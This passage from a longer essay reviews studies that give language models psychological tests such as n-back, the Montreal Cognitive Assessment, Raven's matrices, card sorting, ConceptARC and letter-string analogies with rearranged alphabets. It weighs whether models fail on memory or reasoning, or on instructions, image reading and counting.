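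In *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, Gong and Zhang (2024) proposed a cause for the decline. A Transformer's attention weights for a given position add up to one, so more weight on one letter leaves less for the others. They trained tiny Transformers, with one layer and one set of attention weights, to do n-back from scratch. As the models learned to put more weight on the letter n places back, their accuracy rose. At higher n the weights were more spread out and accuracy was lower, so the researchers inferred that this spreading might cause the limit. However, most versions with a second layer or more sets of weights scored above 95%, and the researchers cautioned against comparing their models directly with pretrained ones.

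### Finding out which task a model is doing

Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, reused Gong and colleagues' letter sequences but changed the answers. Instead of "m" or a dash, the model had to name the current letter and the letter n places back, then call them identical or different. A wrong answer therefore showed which letter the model had picked. Each test also began with a solved sequence of 24 letters. All eight models named the right letter every time in 1-back, but they differed enormously after that:

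| Model | Right letter named in 2-back (%) | In 3-back (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 9 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 17 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15 | 20 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 14 | 22 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51 | 43 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 57 | 36 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 81 | 84 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99 | 93 |

Hu and Lewis then tested one open model from each of the three groups. They wrote three sets of answers for the same letters, correct for 1-back, 2-back and 3-back respectively, and measured the probability each model assigned to the letters named in each set. A model that has understood 2-back instructions should assign the highest probability to the 2-back answers. Llama 70B did so from the instructions alone. Gemma 27B favored the 1-back answers until it had seen the solved sequence, and Qwen 14B still favored them afterwards.

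Next they followed the models' own answers from letter to letter. In 2-back, Qwen 14B gave 1-back answers throughout. Gemma began correctly, but about halfway through the sequence 1-back answers became more common than 2-back ones. To find out why, the researchers replaced the first part of Gemma's record with 1-back answers. The more they replaced, the more strongly Gemma favoured 1-back for the rest of the sequence, so a few early mistakes could lead it to switch to the wrong task. An average over the whole sequence hides this switch and makes the model appear to have a mediocre memory. Hu and Lewis say that GPT-3.5 drifted too, although in this group they published detailed curves only for Gemma.

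A model that answers as if the task were 1-back may have misunderstood the instruction, or it may have understood 2-back but failed to locate the right letter and used the nearest one instead. Hu and Lewis tried a format in which the model recited the last n letters before each comparison, and even the weakest models improved greatly. The format may have made the task clearer, but it also made the search easier, because the letter the model needed for 2-back was now in its previous answer, labelled "1 back". The researchers set these results aside because people would not have time to recite the letters.

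The researchers also tried teaching the task as an experimenter would teach a person, with four-letter practice sequences and corrections. Qwen 14B failed to complete two correct sequences in a row in ten attempts, which is further evidence that it had not understood the task. But the practice lowered Llama 70B's 3-back score from 93% to 62%, so a procedure that makes the test fairer for people does not necessarily do so for a model.

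### The decline that remains

Llama 70B evidently understood the task, so Hu and Lewis tested it up to 10-back. For every n up to 9, it assigned higher probability to the answers for the correct n than to those for any other n. Its performance still declined as n increased, and at 10-back it named the right letter 57% of the time, or 72% when first given solved examples of every level from 1-back up. These figures may overstate its performance, because they appear to include the first ten letters, for which the right answer is "none". If Llama got all of those right, it named the correct letter for only about 26% of the other fourteen, or 51% with the graded examples.

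Hu and Lewis have therefore shown that part of the gap between models comes from misunderstanding or losing the instruction, and that a score like GPT-3.5's cannot be read as a memory capacity of three, but not that capable models have no limit. The attention patterns they examined did little to explain the decline. In the strong Qwen model, one set of weights put 72% of its attention on the right letter, compared with at most 39% in the weak one. But in Llama 70B, which performed best, the highest figure was under 9%.

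Self-attention itself cannot be the cause. In *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer Transformer to do working memory tasks perfectly, while much larger pretrained models struggled with them. In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) found that his earlier proposal holds only for models with a single attention layer. In a two-layer model, the first layer can copy the earlier letter forward and the second can compare it with the current letter.

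Gong tested 15 pretrained models and checked for the drift that Hu and Lewis had found. Some other n fit a model's answers better than the correct one in only 14 of 90 cases. But median d′ still fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back. Most of the errors involved lures, which are letters that match an earlier letter at a distance close to n but not equal to it. In 2-back, the models typically labeled 79% of the closest lures as matches, compared with 4% of other non-matches.

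When a model missed a match, the attention weights that mattered most for the task were usually on the right letter. A simple classifier using the model's internal state could tell matches from lures almost perfectly, though the model's own answers barely distinguished them. Gong concluded that the other letters interfere when the model turns this information into an answer. Sharpening the attention raised d′ by only about 0.05, whereas partly erasing the identity of every letter except the right one raised it by 0.60.

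That is good evidence that the letters are not lost, but it does not entirely rule out a misunderstanding. A model answering the question "has this letter appeared recently?" would also mark lures as matches. Erasing the other letters would correct its answers too, because the only recent letter left intact would be the right one. Gong's check compared the answers with n-back rules and might have missed this. His largest model had 14 billion parameters, so the results are also weak evidence about the leading models of 2026.

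### Long lists and simple manipulations

The n-back is only one test of working memory, and language models do far better than people on others. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, tested six open models on memory and executive function, with 30 variations of each prompt. They extended this work in *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2026). The models repeated lists of 50 digits almost perfectly, while people manage about seven. Reversing the digits was much harder. With 15 digits, accuracy ranged from 0% for Qwen2 7B to 83% for Llama 3.1 70B, though people can usually reverse only five.

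The battery's n-back scores were close to the human ones, but they show the problem with the test. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B scored only 76% and 78% on 1-back, although both had scored perfectly on it in Hu and Lewis's study. Both models could clearly remember one letter, so something about the prompt or answer format must have lowered their scores.

The models did worse than people on the tests of control. In the flanker task, they had to respond to the middle letter of a string such as BBCBB and ignore the rest. When the surrounding letters called for the other response, accuracy was roughly 40% to 60%, compared with at least 93% for people. The models also did badly at sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. De Langis and colleagues take these results as a sign of weak executive function. But the flanker task has only two possible answers, so the models' scores on it are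 near chance. A model that consistently followed the surrounding letters would score close to zero. The researchers also suggest that the models may have had trouble identifying the middle letter. A reasoning version of Llama 8B scored 91%, compared with 47% for the ordinary version, so the ordinary version's failure did not reflect a fixed limit of models that size.

De Langis and colleagues also compared the models' direct answers with the probabilities they assigned to the correct ones. Qwen2 7B was equally inaccurate at reversing 15, 20 and 30 digits, but it assigned the correct answer a lower probability at 30. In the flanker task, conflicting letters lowered the probability of the correct response even when the model answered correctly. Probabilities can reveal differences between answers that all count as right or all count as wrong, but they do not by themselves show why the correct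 answer is improbable. Hu and Lewis got closer to the reason because they compared the correct answers with the answers that a specific misunderstanding would produce.

### Remembering what is still on the page

In an n-back test, people have to remember earlier letters, but a language model can look back at them because the whole sequence stays in its input. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, therefore argue that the test examines how a model uses its context window, the text it can take in at once, rather than its working memory. This seems right about storage, since a person with the list printed in front of them would not be taking a memory test. In a model, n-back measures whether it can keep to an instruction, find an item by its position and use it without interference from similar items. Many psychologists think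 that such interference also limits human working memory, so the comparison has some meaning, but it is unclear what a capacity of "three items" would mean for a system that still has all 24.

Huang and colleagues designed tests in which the key information never appears in the text. In one, they told a model to think of a number from 1 to 10 and then, in separate conversations, asked whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. If the model picks one number each time, its rates of answering "yes" to the ten questions must add up to about 1. For 11 of the 17 models, the total was below 0.05 because they answered "no" to almost every question. This is strong evidence that those models had not settled on a number, however well they might do on tests where the letters are visible in the text.

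Another of their tests is less convincing. GPT-4o had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. It contradicted itself in 173 of 200 games, which the researchers attribute to its failure to keep the same object in mind. But when they told GPT-4o the object at every step, so that it had nothing to remember, it still contradicted itself in 158.

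## Memory, sorting and pattern tests given as text and as images

In the n-back studies, the models received the letters as text. Many other psychological tests use pictures or ask people to draw, so a model can lose points for reasons unrelated to memory or reasoning. A well-known example is a December 2024 study in the BMJ, a British medical journal, in which doctors gave chatbots a screening test for dementia.

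### A dementia test for chatbots

Dayan, Uliel and Koplewitz (2024), in *Age against the machine*, gave five chatbots the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short test that doctors use to look for early signs of dementia. It is worth 30 points, and a score of 26 or above counts as normal. Only ChatGPT 4o reached 26:

| Part of the test (points available) | ChatGPT 4o | ChatGPT 4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 | Gemini 1.0 |
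|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail making (1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copying a cube (1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Drawing a clock (3) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Recalling five words (5) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Giving the date and place (6) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Everything else (14) | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| Total (30) | 26 | 25 | 25 | 22 | 16 |

The researchers concluded that almost all the chatbots showed signs of mild cognitive impairment, but ChatGPT and Claude lost points only for drawing and for not saying where they were. Claude replied that the place and city would depend on the user's location. The researchers likened this to the way patients with dementia deflect questions, but it is a reasonable answer from a program that has no information about which data centre it is running in. If the researchers had accepted such answers, Claude and ChatGPT 4 would both have scored 27, which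 is normal.

The researchers typed the instructions instead of reading them aloud, so that poor speech recognition would not look like cognitive impairment. In a task where patients tap whenever they hear the letter A, the chatbots instead read the letters and marked each A with an asterisk or the word "tap".

They made fewer allowances for drawing. In the trail-making task, patients draw a line that connects numbers and letters in ascending order. Claude described the correct line in words, so it had evidently worked out the order, but it drew the line wrongly and scored zero. The chatbots drew either with typed characters or with an image generator. ChatGPT 4o produced a photorealistic clock with its hands in the wrong places. At the time, ChatGPT made such pictures by sending a written description to a separate model, DALL-E 3, so the mistake may not have been the language model's. Asking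 where the hands point at ten past eleven would have tested the language model's knowledge more directly.

Neither Gemini model recalled any of the five words in the memory test, but Gemini 1.5 produced at least four of them after a hint, so it had not lost those words. The words were probably still in the conversation, as the letters were in the n-back tests.

The researchers also showed the chatbots a drawing of several overlapping objects, and none of them named every object. This failure is harder to dismiss, because the task doesn't require the chatbots to draw anything and later studies have found the same weakness. Another picture showed a kitchen in which a boy is about to fall. The chatbots described parts of the scene without expressing concern for him, and the researchers called this an absence of empathy. That interpretation goes too far, because the test asks people only to describe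 the picture.

The BMJ has a tradition of playful Christmas articles, but several news outlets took this one literally, as Language Log's *Age against the machine* pointed out. BMJ Group's press release, *Almost all leading AI chatbots show signs of cognitive decline*, probably contributed to the misreading. "Decline" is the wrong word because an "older" chatbot in this study is one that came out earlier. Gemini 1.0 was weaker than Gemini 1.5 from the start and did not get worse with age.

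Live Science's *Older AI models show signs of cognitive decline, study shows* quotes some of the published replies. Aaron Sterling and Roxana Daneshjou objected that finding a decline would require testing the same model more than once over time, which the researchers had not done. Aya Awwad, a research fellow at Mass General Hospital in Boston, asked why anyone would test these models on visual and spatial skills when hospitals would mostly use them for text. Dayan answered that the humour had a serious purpose, to show how differently people and language models process information, and that this was why his team had questioned the chatbots as they would patients.

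Awwad's objection holds for a chatbot that summarises medical records, but not for one that reads scans. Dayan's answer does not address the drawing problem. The chatbot and the patients may have been given the same instructions, but building a clock out of typed characters is a different test from drawing one with a pencil.

### Three tests in two forms

Giving the same kind of test both as text and as images is more informative. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) did this with ten models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, using a set of three tests they call NeuroCognition.

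Raven's matrices test abstract reasoning. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of patterns with the last one missing. The solver works out how the patterns change along the rows and columns, then chooses the missing one from eight options.

In the spatial working memory test, the model opens boxes one at a time to find a hidden token. When it finds one, another appears in a box that has not yet held that token, so the model has to keep track of which boxes to skip. The hard version has 12 boxes and two different tokens. The score is the share of tokens found, reduced for avoidable errors:

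score = (tokens found / tokens required) × (1 − avoidable errors / valid guesses)

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test measures how flexibly somebody switches between rules. The model matches each card to one of four others by colour, shape or number, and has to discover from feedback which rule applies. After five correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning. The hard version adds background colour as a fourth rule. For each rule, the score is five divided by the number of guesses the model needed, or zero if it never got five in a row. The table shows the multiple-choice version of Raven's matrices and the hard versions of the other two tests:

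| Model | Raven's, text | Raven's, images | Spatial memory, text | Spatial memory, images | Card sorting, text | Card sorting, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.540 | 0.279 | 1.000 | 0.631 | 0.815 | 0.794 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.585 | 0.400 | 1.000 | 0.793 | 0.776 | 0.805 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.560 | 0.207 | 0.866 | 0.005 | 0.773 | 0.710 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.505 | 0.100 | 0.983 | 0.009 | 0.825 | 0.060 |
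| o4-mini | 0.450 | 0.207 | 0.811 | 0.005 | 0.792 | 0.277 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.485 | 0.493 | 0.760 | 0.135 | 0.233 | 0.071 |

Most scores are lower with images than with text. However, GPT-5's card sorting score barely changed with images, and Gemini 3 Pro's improved slightly. Qwen3-VL scored about the same on the text and image forms of Raven's matrices, and on the easy version of card sorting it did better with images (0.420) than with text (0.230). The effect of images therefore depends on the model and on what it has to find in the picture.

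The study's human benchmarks are only partly based on measured scores. People average about 81% on the picture version of Raven's matrices, but nobody has tested them on the text version. For the other two tests, the researchers calculated what a careful person should score. On hard card sorting, a perfect reasoner with the worst possible luck needs nine guesses per rule, which gives a score of 5/9, or 0.556. Real people make mistakes, so a model that beats this figure is doing well, but we don't know how far it would outscore ordinary people.

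### Lost boxes and misread cards

Grok 4.1 Fast's score fell from 0.983 to 0.009 mainly because it had trouble giving the boxes' locations. In the runs that included images, it named a nonexistent box about 78 times per run. A model with a poor memory would keep returning to real boxes, but Grok reopened an empty box only about four times per run and almost never tried one whose tokens it had already found.

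The two versions of the test also required different answers. In the text version the boxes were numbered, but in the image version the model had to identify a box by its position on a grid. Some of the errors in the image version may come from naming positions rather than seeing them.

GPT-5, by contrast, named few boxes that did not exist, and its score on the hard version rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when the researchers gave it written information along with the image. It could evidently keep track of 12 boxes, but not from images alone. The written information hardly helped Grok, which scored 0.017.

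Haznitrama and colleagues then gave some of the models notes on every turn, stating the current situation and everything the model had done so far. In the hard text version, the notes raised GLM 4.5V's score from 0.536 to 0.851, which suggests that it had been losing track. The notes did little for most models when the test combined images and text, even in the easy version. The researchers conclude that many models still struggle to maintain working memory and that notes do not help. The opposite seems more likely, since a model that fails with a complete record in front of it was probably not limited by memory.

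A similar objection applies to the card-sorting errors. The researchers counted how often a model chose wrongly after getting three matches in a row, and took this as a failure to stick with a rule it had found. By this measure, Grok 4.1 Fast failed on about a third of such turns in the easy image version. But a model that keeps to the colour rule and mistakes orange for red will also choose the wrong card. Since Grok sorted well when it read descriptions of the cards, it is at least as likely to have misread the card images as to have abandoned the rule. Researchers could check this by asking the model to describe each card before matching it.

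### Raven's matrices with different puzzles

For Raven's matrices, the comparison between text and images is confounded because the two versions used different puzzles. The picture version used 140 puzzles from RAVEN, an existing set of computer-generated figures, and the text version used 200 new puzzles made of strings of characters. The text puzzles may have been easier or harder than the picture puzzles, so GPT-5's scores of 54% and 28% don't measure how much the picture format hurt its performance.

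Describing the RAVEN figures in words would fix this. A program drew the figures, so researchers could generate exact descriptions of the shapes, sizes and positions and give the same 140 puzzles as text and as images.

The models also had difficulties that didn't come from reading pictures. With text, the researchers found that models invented numerical patterns and overlooked simple rules in favour of elaborate ones. When the researchers switched off reasoning mode for four models, all four improved on the multiple-choice text puzzles, by 17 to 43 percentage points. GLM 4.5V improved the most, from 3.5% to 46%. Guessing among eight options would give 12.5%, so the score of 3.5% suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer with reasoning on. With images, switching off reasoning had no consistent effect.

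In another experiment, the models received hints about the kinds of pattern to look for. The hints probably helped a little on text puzzles for which the models had to write out the answer instead of choosing it, raising accuracy by about five points on average. Haznitrama and colleagues report no significant effect and suggest that many models lack core abilities in abstract reasoning. They give a p-value of 0.45 for the five-point gain, which would mean that chance alone often produces a difference this large. But the standard test that reproduces the paper's other two p-values gives about 0.02 for this one. With images, the average change was close to zero, as one would expect if the models could not make out the figures well enough to use a hint.

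Problems with vision may not fully explain models' low scores on the picture matrices. Among six models, scores on the matrices correlated strongly (0.87) with scores on ARC-AGI-2, a harder relative of the ConceptARC puzzles that models usually receive as digits. This would be surprising if the matrices measured only vision, but six models are too few to conclude much from.

### Testing vision by itself

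GPT-5 could tell a card's colour and shape but lost track of boxes on a grid. Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2025), in *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests*, had already found a similar pattern in earlier models. They gave 51 vision tests to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Many of the tests came from sets that neurologists use with patients who have had a stroke or other brain injury, and the rest came from experimental psychology.

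The tests covered three broad stages of vision. In the simplest, the viewer judged basic features, such as which of two lines was longer. Intermediate tests required the viewer to group contours or separate overlapping shapes. The most advanced required the viewer to recognise objects, for example from an outline or an unusual angle. The researchers compared the models with published results for healthy adults and, where these did not exist, with 60 people they recruited online.

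On average, the models were slightly better than people at recognising objects but much worse on the simple and intermediate tests. Doctors usually treat a score more than two standard deviations below the healthy average as a sign of impairment. GPT-4o and Claude each scored that low on 18 of 50 tests, and Gemini on 16.

The models may also have done better on the recognition tests because those mostly asked them to name something, while the simpler tests tended to ask them to compare images or pick a match. The best evidence against this explanation is a pair of naming tests. The models named letters and shapes as well as people did when these appeared normally, but much less well when the same letters and shapes overlapped. Only the overlap had changed, so the answer format cannot explain the difference. The chatbots in the BMJ study also had trouble with overlapping objects.

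The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study*, a February 2026 account of the research, compares the results to visual form agnosia, a difficulty in interpreting shapes that can follow brain damage. People with this condition usually have trouble recognising objects too, and Storrs says the models' pattern would be extremely rare in a person. She suggests that the models learned from many captions that name the objects in a picture, but few that describe the exact length or position of a line. This plausible explanation would account for why the models were good at silhouettes of bears and bad at unfamiliar blobs, but the study can't confirm it because it did not vary the training data.

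### Number grids and coloured grids

ConceptARC allows a fairer comparison of text and images than the Raven's matrices in NeuroCognition because every puzzle exists both as a picture and as rows of digits. In 2023, *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* tested earlier models on these puzzles and concluded that a large gap remained between AI and people. By 2025, o3 outperformed people when it was given the puzzles as digits. Beger and colleagues then examined the rules behind the answers.

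They sorted the rules into three groups. An intended rule captured the puzzle designers' idea. An unintended rule fitted all the examples but relied on something else, and an incorrect rule did not fit the examples. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the values that occurred least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This rule fitted the examples and produced the right answer, but it would fail on most other rows.

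When o3 worked from digits and could run Python, about 27% of its correct grids came with unintended or incorrect rules. The figure was about the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The human figure is less certain because the researchers could not classify about a fifth of people's rules. A model may also have stated one rule and used another, but the grid followed the stated rule in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked.

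With pictures, the models found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. The figures below are percentages of all 480 puzzles, with Python allowed:

| Model, working from pictures | Intended rule stated | Correct grid |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 40.0 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.5 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.4 | 6.9 |

Gemini could state the idea behind nearly a quarter of the puzzles but got only one in seventeen right. This may be partly because of how the models had to answer. People coloured in a grid with an editing tool, but the models always had to write theirs as rows of digits, so when the puzzles were given as pictures, they also had to convert colours to digits.

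Pictures also made the intended rules harder for o3 to find. From digits, it gave both an intended rule and a correct grid on roughly 55% of all puzzles, and it sometimes found the intended rule but got the grid wrong. From pictures, it found the intended rule on only 40%, counting both correct and incorrect grids. Its score on the grids themselves fell much more, by over half. This fits the Bongard-LOGO results in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, where most errors were errors of perception.

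### Easy pictures and the models of 2026

The models in these studies are now old, and newer models interpret images much better. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try.

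The questions come in groups of four that test the same skill with small changes. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four correctly on four tries each, for a total of 16 correct answers. On this stricter measure, the nine best models scored 83% to 97% on groups of text questions and 64% to 89% on groups with images. Kelly and colleagues attributed 73% of all wrong answers to errors of visual perception. The most common of these errors were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. The models also made mistakes with partly hidden or overlapping objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, as the 2024 models had.

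The 73% partly reflects the mix of questions. About 58% included images, so image questions would have produced more than half of the errors even if they had been no harder than the rest. The researchers also included only questions that at least one model got wrong, so the set does not represent everyday use. An AI model, Claude Fable 5.2, assigned the causes after reading one wrong answer per model for each question, but a second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, attributed almost the same share to perception.

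Varying how much the models reason gives better evidence that vision is a separate problem. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from high to low lowered its strict score on mathematical and symbolic questions from 97.5% to 55.1%, but lowered its score on vision questions only from 69.9% to 66.8%. A year earlier, o3 showed much the same pattern on ConceptARC. More reasoning is unlikely to help if a model has misread the picture.

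People and models also did poorly on different tasks. On the questions the researchers first drafted, people were most accurate at vision and least accurate at mathematics and symbol tasks, while the models showed the reverse order. A task that is trivial for people therefore may not be trivial for a model, and a simple picture added to a memory test may be the hardest part of the test for a model.

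This does not apply equally to every model. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model in the study, had a strict score of 90.2% on vision questions and 88.9% on reasoning and language. For Claude Fable 5.1, the gap between text and image groups was 46 points. A convincing explanation for one model's failure may be wrong for another's, even if both models were released in the same year.

### What else changes with the format

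Turning a picture into text usually changes several things at once, so poor vision may not explain all of the difference between a model's text and image scores.

Describing a visual puzzle in text solves part of it. Somebody who reads "two red triangles" doesn't have to decide which marks belong together, count them or notice that colour might matter. In Raven's matrices, identifying the parts is arguably some of the reasoning that the test should measure. A text version that names the parts may therefore require less reasoning as well as less visual perception.

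Text can also add clues, as the order of the digits did in ConceptARC, or hide them. Typing a grid row by row puts cells that touch vertically far apart in the text, so a model has to piece together a shape that people see at a glance. Practice with a format may also affect results. Researchers have long given ARC puzzles to models as digits, and Beger and colleagues report preliminary signs that models have become overly attuned to that format.

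The comparison with people is incomplete because people solved the ConceptARC and RAVEN puzzles from pictures, and nobody has tested them on the digits or character strings that the models were given. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might use some of the same shortcuts if they had to work from digits.

A simple way to separate seeing from reasoning is to have the model describe the item before solving it. If the description is wrong, the answer reveals little about the model's reasoning, but the tester can supply a correct description and see whether the model then succeeds. If the description is right and the answer is wrong, poor vision is a much less likely explanation. The method is imperfect because asking for a description gives the model extra steps and may draw its attention to details it would have missed. Factorial designs, which vary several factors in every combination,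 can address some of these problems.

### When poor vision is the finding

Some tests are meant to measure vision, which a text version would not do. Tangtartharakul and Storrs set out to test vision, so a model that misjudged the length of a line failed at the ability they were measuring. Anyone choosing a model to read X-rays would also need to test it on images, since it would have to work from them.

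Conclusions from these tests have to match what was tested, though. GPT-5's score of 0.631 on spatial memory with images is good evidence that it had trouble keeping track of boxes in pictures, but not that its working memory was weak. Likewise, the chatbots in the BMJ study drew clocks badly, but that isn't a sign of dementia.

Even a real visual failure doesn't show which part of the model caused it. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a collection of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, warns that failures on it reveal gaps in capability but don't establish their causes. The image encoder may lose the relevant detail, or the language model may receive it and fail to use it, as Qwen2-VL did with the ink colour in the Stroop test. Tangtartharakul and Storrs cite similar evidence from open models. The encoders captured relations such as relative length and orientation, but the language models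 could not use them well without further training, so better encoders alone would not have been enough.

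## Letter-string analogies with a rearranged alphabet

A model doesn't need good vision to solve puzzles made of typed letters, but it may still need abilities other than the one being tested. Letter-string analogies are meant to test reasoning by analogy. Several language models began to fail them when researchers rearranged the alphabet, and researchers have disagreed ever since about whether the cause is poor reasoning or just poor counting.

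### Two problems, step by step

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed these puzzles as a simple setting for studying how people make analogies. An ordinary one looks like this:

a b c d → a b c e

i j k l → ?

In the first line, only the last letter changes, from d to e, the next letter of the alphabet. The letter after l is m, so the answer is i j k m. The rule "replace the last letter with e" would also fit and give i j k e, but most people prefer i j k m, and researchers score that as correct.

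A harder version comes with a made-up alphabet. It begins x y l k w b f z t, goes on with n j r q a h v g m, and ends with u o p d i c s e. The puzzle is:

q a h v → q a h m

k w b f → ?

Again only the last letter changes. In this alphabet the order is v, g, m, so going from v to m is two steps forward, whereas in the usual alphabet it is nine steps back. Two steps forward from f, past z, is t, so the answer is k w b t. The solver has to count twice, first to measure the step in the example and then to take the same step from f. If the step is one, as in b f z t → b f z n, the solver only has to see which letter comes next.

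### From GPT-3's success to the altered alphabets

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023), Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave several kinds of analogy problem to people and to GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. GPT-3 matched or beat people in most settings, and it outscored the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of letter-string problem. The researchers concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to solve new analogy problems without training on them.

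Letter-string puzzles are discussed on many web pages, as Webb and his colleagues acknowledged during peer review, so GPT-3 might have learned a routine that works only with the usual alphabet. Researchers can check for this by altering the test items so that memorised answers no longer help. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) calls such items "counterfactual tasks" and gives arithmetic in base 9 as an example. A model with a general procedure should do about as well on the altered items as on the originals, while a model whose procedure depends on the usual conditions should do worse. This assumes that the alteration doesn't make the items harder in some other way.

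Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, tested GPT-3 with the made-up alphabet above and steps of two. It scored below 10% on four of the six types of problem, while 121 students did about as well as on the original puzzles. The researchers inferred that GPT-3's earlier success came from its training data. It still did well at removing a repeated letter and sorting letters into order, but Hodel and West point out that neither requires finding a letter that is not already in the string. GPT-3 also did worse on most types when they lengthened the step but kept the usual alphabet, so the unfamiliar alphabet was not the only cause of its errors.

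In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell changed the alphabet more gradually. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or replaced the letters with symbols, and kept the step at one. Averaged over all the alphabets, including the usual one, people solved 75% of the problems, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well with every alphabet. The models did worse with the rearranged ones and worse again with symbols. Lewis and Mitchell took this as a challenge to the claim that the models reason by analogy in a general way. The final version of their longer study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models* (2025), narrowed their conclusion from language models in general to OpenAI's GPT models.

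Lewis and Mitchell also checked whether the models could read the new alphabets by asking which letter came after or before a given one. GPT-4 named the next letter at least 99% of the time and the previous one at least 93% of the time.

### Letting GPT-4 run code

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied that the altered alphabet had added an auxiliary task demand. They argued that a model must convert letters into positions in the new alphabet, which requires counting along a list, and that language models count badly. They tested GPT-4 on problems that used Hodel and West's alphabet with steps of one and two. GPT-4 on its own solved 21.7% of the problems, but a version that could write and run Python code did about as well as people.

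The first version of the reply, by Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), breaks down GPT-4's errors with code. The numbers of correct answers follow from them:

| Type of problem | Example in the usual alphabet | Correct out of 10, step of one | Correct out of 10, step of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | a b c d → a b c d e | 10 | 1 |
| Move the last letter forward | a b c d → a b c e | 10 | 9 |
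| Move the first letter back | b c d e → a c d e | 8 | 8 |
| Remove a repeated letter | a b b c d → a b c d | 9 | 9 |
| Fix the sequence | a b c w e → a b c d e | 0 | 0 |
| Sort | a d c b e → a b c d e | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 40 out of 60 | 30 out of 60 |

In the main control, the same code-running version of GPT-4 was told not to run code, and its score fell to 22.5%. Both conditions used the same model and any hidden instructions that come with the code tool, so the improvement must have come from using the code. Letting GPT-4 write out its reasoning without code helped a little, but it still did worse than both people and GPT-4 with code.

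Hodel and West had published their problems before GPT-4's training data ended, so the researchers also had to rule out memorised answers. GPT-4 with code did almost exactly as well on a second, newly shuffled alphabet. An older version of GPT-4, whose training data ended before the problems were published, did about as badly without code as the newer one.

Nine of the errors in the table are particularly good evidence for the counting explanation. On ten problems, GPT-4 had to extend a sequence by a step of two. On nine of them it assumed a step of one, without running code to measure it, and answered incorrectly. On the tenth it measured the step with code and answered correctly.

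GPT-4 performed at a "roughly human level" in the reply, but it may have matched a fairly weak group. Webb and his colleagues recruited 196 people online, and those given problems with steps of two solved only 51.5% of them, a figure quoted in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026). Hodel and West's students did well on the same kind of problem, and Lewis and Mitchell's participants averaged 75% with steps of one, compared with 67% for GPT-4 with code. However, the studies differed in their instructions and problems.

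### Whether code does some of the reasoning

The first version of the reply includes GPT-4's full answer to the problem with q a h v. GPT-4 wrote a program that looked up the letters' positions, counting from zero, and returned 12, 13, 14, 15 for the first string and 12, 13, 14, 17 for the second. GPT-4 then wrote that the last position had risen by two while the others stayed the same, and ran a second program to move f forward by two. GPT-4 worked out the rule itself and used code only to look up positions and do the addition.

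Even so, the lookup changed the problem a good deal by turning an unfamiliar order of letters into a short series of numbers. Language models have seen many number series in training. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, object that nobody needs to know that b is the sixth letter to solve these puzzles. A solver only needs to understand what "next" and "previous" mean in the new alphabet, and changing the alphabet was meant to test that understanding. They add that Hofstadter and Mitchell deliberately kept arithmetic out of letter-string puzzles. In their view, code helped most where number patterns were useful and less with fixing and sorting sequences.

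They are right about steps of one, the only kind in their simplest problems. GPT-4 could nearly always name the next letter, yet it did much worse than people on those problems. The objection is weaker for steps of two. Millière and Rathkopf side with Webb on these, because even someone who never numbers the letters has to keep track of how many times to move forward or back. This is trivial for a person with the alphabet in view, who can put a finger on v and move it to m.

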